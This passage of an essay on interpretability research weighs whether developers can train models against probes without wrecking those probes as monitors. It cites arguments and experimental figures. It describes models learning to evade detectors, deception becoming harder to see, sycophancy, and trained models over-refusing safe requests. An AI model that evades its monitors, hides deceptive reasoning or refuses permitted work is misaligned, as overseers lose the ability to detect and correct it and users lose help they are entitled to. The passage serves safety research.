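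The direction did not reveal what in the data had taught the model to be sycophantic. On the training examples, the words that most activated it looked much like those that activated a random direction, and automatic descriptions of it mostly mentioned formatting and the ends of sentences. Other penalties on the same direction failed, and the researchers can only suggest why. If interpretability researchers measured their progress by results like this, they could become much better at controlling models without becoming much better at explaining them. That may be enough for sycophancy, which a simple test can detect, but it would not give developers the standard they need for problems they can't test for.

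### Training on a model's internals

A more serious objection to learning by training is that it may ruin the interpretability tools. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the standard objection that training against a detector also rewards what the detector misses. Models trained this way have sometimes evaded the detector without behaving any better. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and save the tools for detecting misbehavior.

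Nanda replies that developers always train on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. They accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat its internals differently. Whether training on internals does more harm is an empirical question that researchers can't answer without trying it. He also doubts that interpretability tools are good enough yet to serve as the final test.

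In a comment on the essay, one reader answers that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals. But if the developer trains on internals, a clean result may only mean that the bad reasoning has become harder to see, and there is nothing further to check. Nanda responds that there are many tools for examining internals, and some can keep working when another fails. This seems right, but a developer would need evidence about which tools fail together before relying on the ones that remain.

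Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and looks for a design that avoids the problem. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read their beliefs and turn them into a reward. He suggests that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update the beliefs and rewards update the desires, so the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs it depends on. Byrnes later added that rewards could still reinforce undetected deception if it first arose by chance. He considers the approach worth studying but far from proven.

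Language models have no such separation, but developers can get part of the benefit. Fel and colleagues show what happens when a probe gives each text a score and training pushes the average score down. The slope of the average is

average of (score × slope of the text's log-probability) + average of (slope of the score)

The first term makes high-scoring texts less likely. The second changes the internal values that the probe reads, which changes how it scores a given text. A developer who uses the score only as a reward drops the second term. Training can still change those internal values indirectly, so a developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as in *Features as Rewards*.

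This greatly affected whether the original probe still worked after training. The first row below gives the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions in the forbidden-file experiment. The second gives its AUC for recognising harmful answers.

| What the probe detects | Before training | After training with both terms | After training with the reward term only |
|---|---|---|---|
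| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

These results complicate the claim in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that developers can train against probes without losing oversight. Researchers with no connection to Goodfire wrote that paper and based the claim on new probes fitted after training. Fel and colleagues also found that new probes worked, with an AUC for harmful answers of 0.84 to 0.86 even when training had used both terms. But the probe from before training had become unreliable, and a developer who kept using it might not notice.

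Fitting a new probe also requires correctly labelled examples. People can easily label harmful answers by reading them, but hidden aims are much harder to label because nobody can detect them from the text, which is why the developer wants the probe.

The two groups also disagree about which method improves behaviour more. Fel and colleagues report that rewards from a frozen copy cut a score for harmful answers from about 0.70 to 0.01. The other group's method lowered it to 0.16 on one model and 0.19 on another. But the frozen copy's rewards made the models refuse 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the other method. Each setting had only one training run, and Goodfire's researchers did the comparison, so it needs independent replication.

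*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) gives figures on how well detectors still work after training that did not use them. The researchers had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and rated the replies with either a probe or a text classifier. They then trained the model to prefer the reply rated least toxic to the one rated most toxic, and checked the results with probes trained beforehand on separate data and with new probes fitted afterwards.

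| What picked the replies | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with probes reduced the share of toxic replies, which was 23% before training. The first row weakens the case for the rule that developers should train only on outputs, because training only on outputs can also make internal detectors less accurate.

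The experiment is too small to settle much. The researchers ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so 11% and 14% differ by three replies. The classifier that measured toxicity also picked the replies in the first row, which gives that row an advantage. The held-out probes had the same design as the training probes and read the same layer, so they show little about whether a very different tool would have kept working. The researchers also say they can't tell whether the model stopped reasoning in toxic ways or only stopped writing toxic replies.

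A second part of the study included the probe's score in the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and with the penalty it still rose to 35%. Probes fitted afterwards were still accurate, with AUCs of 0.957 to 0.973.

For larger models, Goodfire proposes using some tools in training and different ones in testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A developer tests a finished model much less often and can use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. This division is sensible, but Goodfire acknowledges that most current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information. If training produced a model that stored information differently, the training tools and the test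 tools could fail together.

The case for an exception to Mowshowitz's rule is therefore strongest when the model can easily learn the intended behaviour, the probe's score enters training only as a reward, and the developer holds back a check that doesn't share the probe's weaknesses. Reducing false claims comes close to meeting these conditions, because telling the truth or admitting uncertainty is easy to learn and a search can check the facts. A developer who wanted to remove hidden aims from a very capable model might meet only the condition about rewards.
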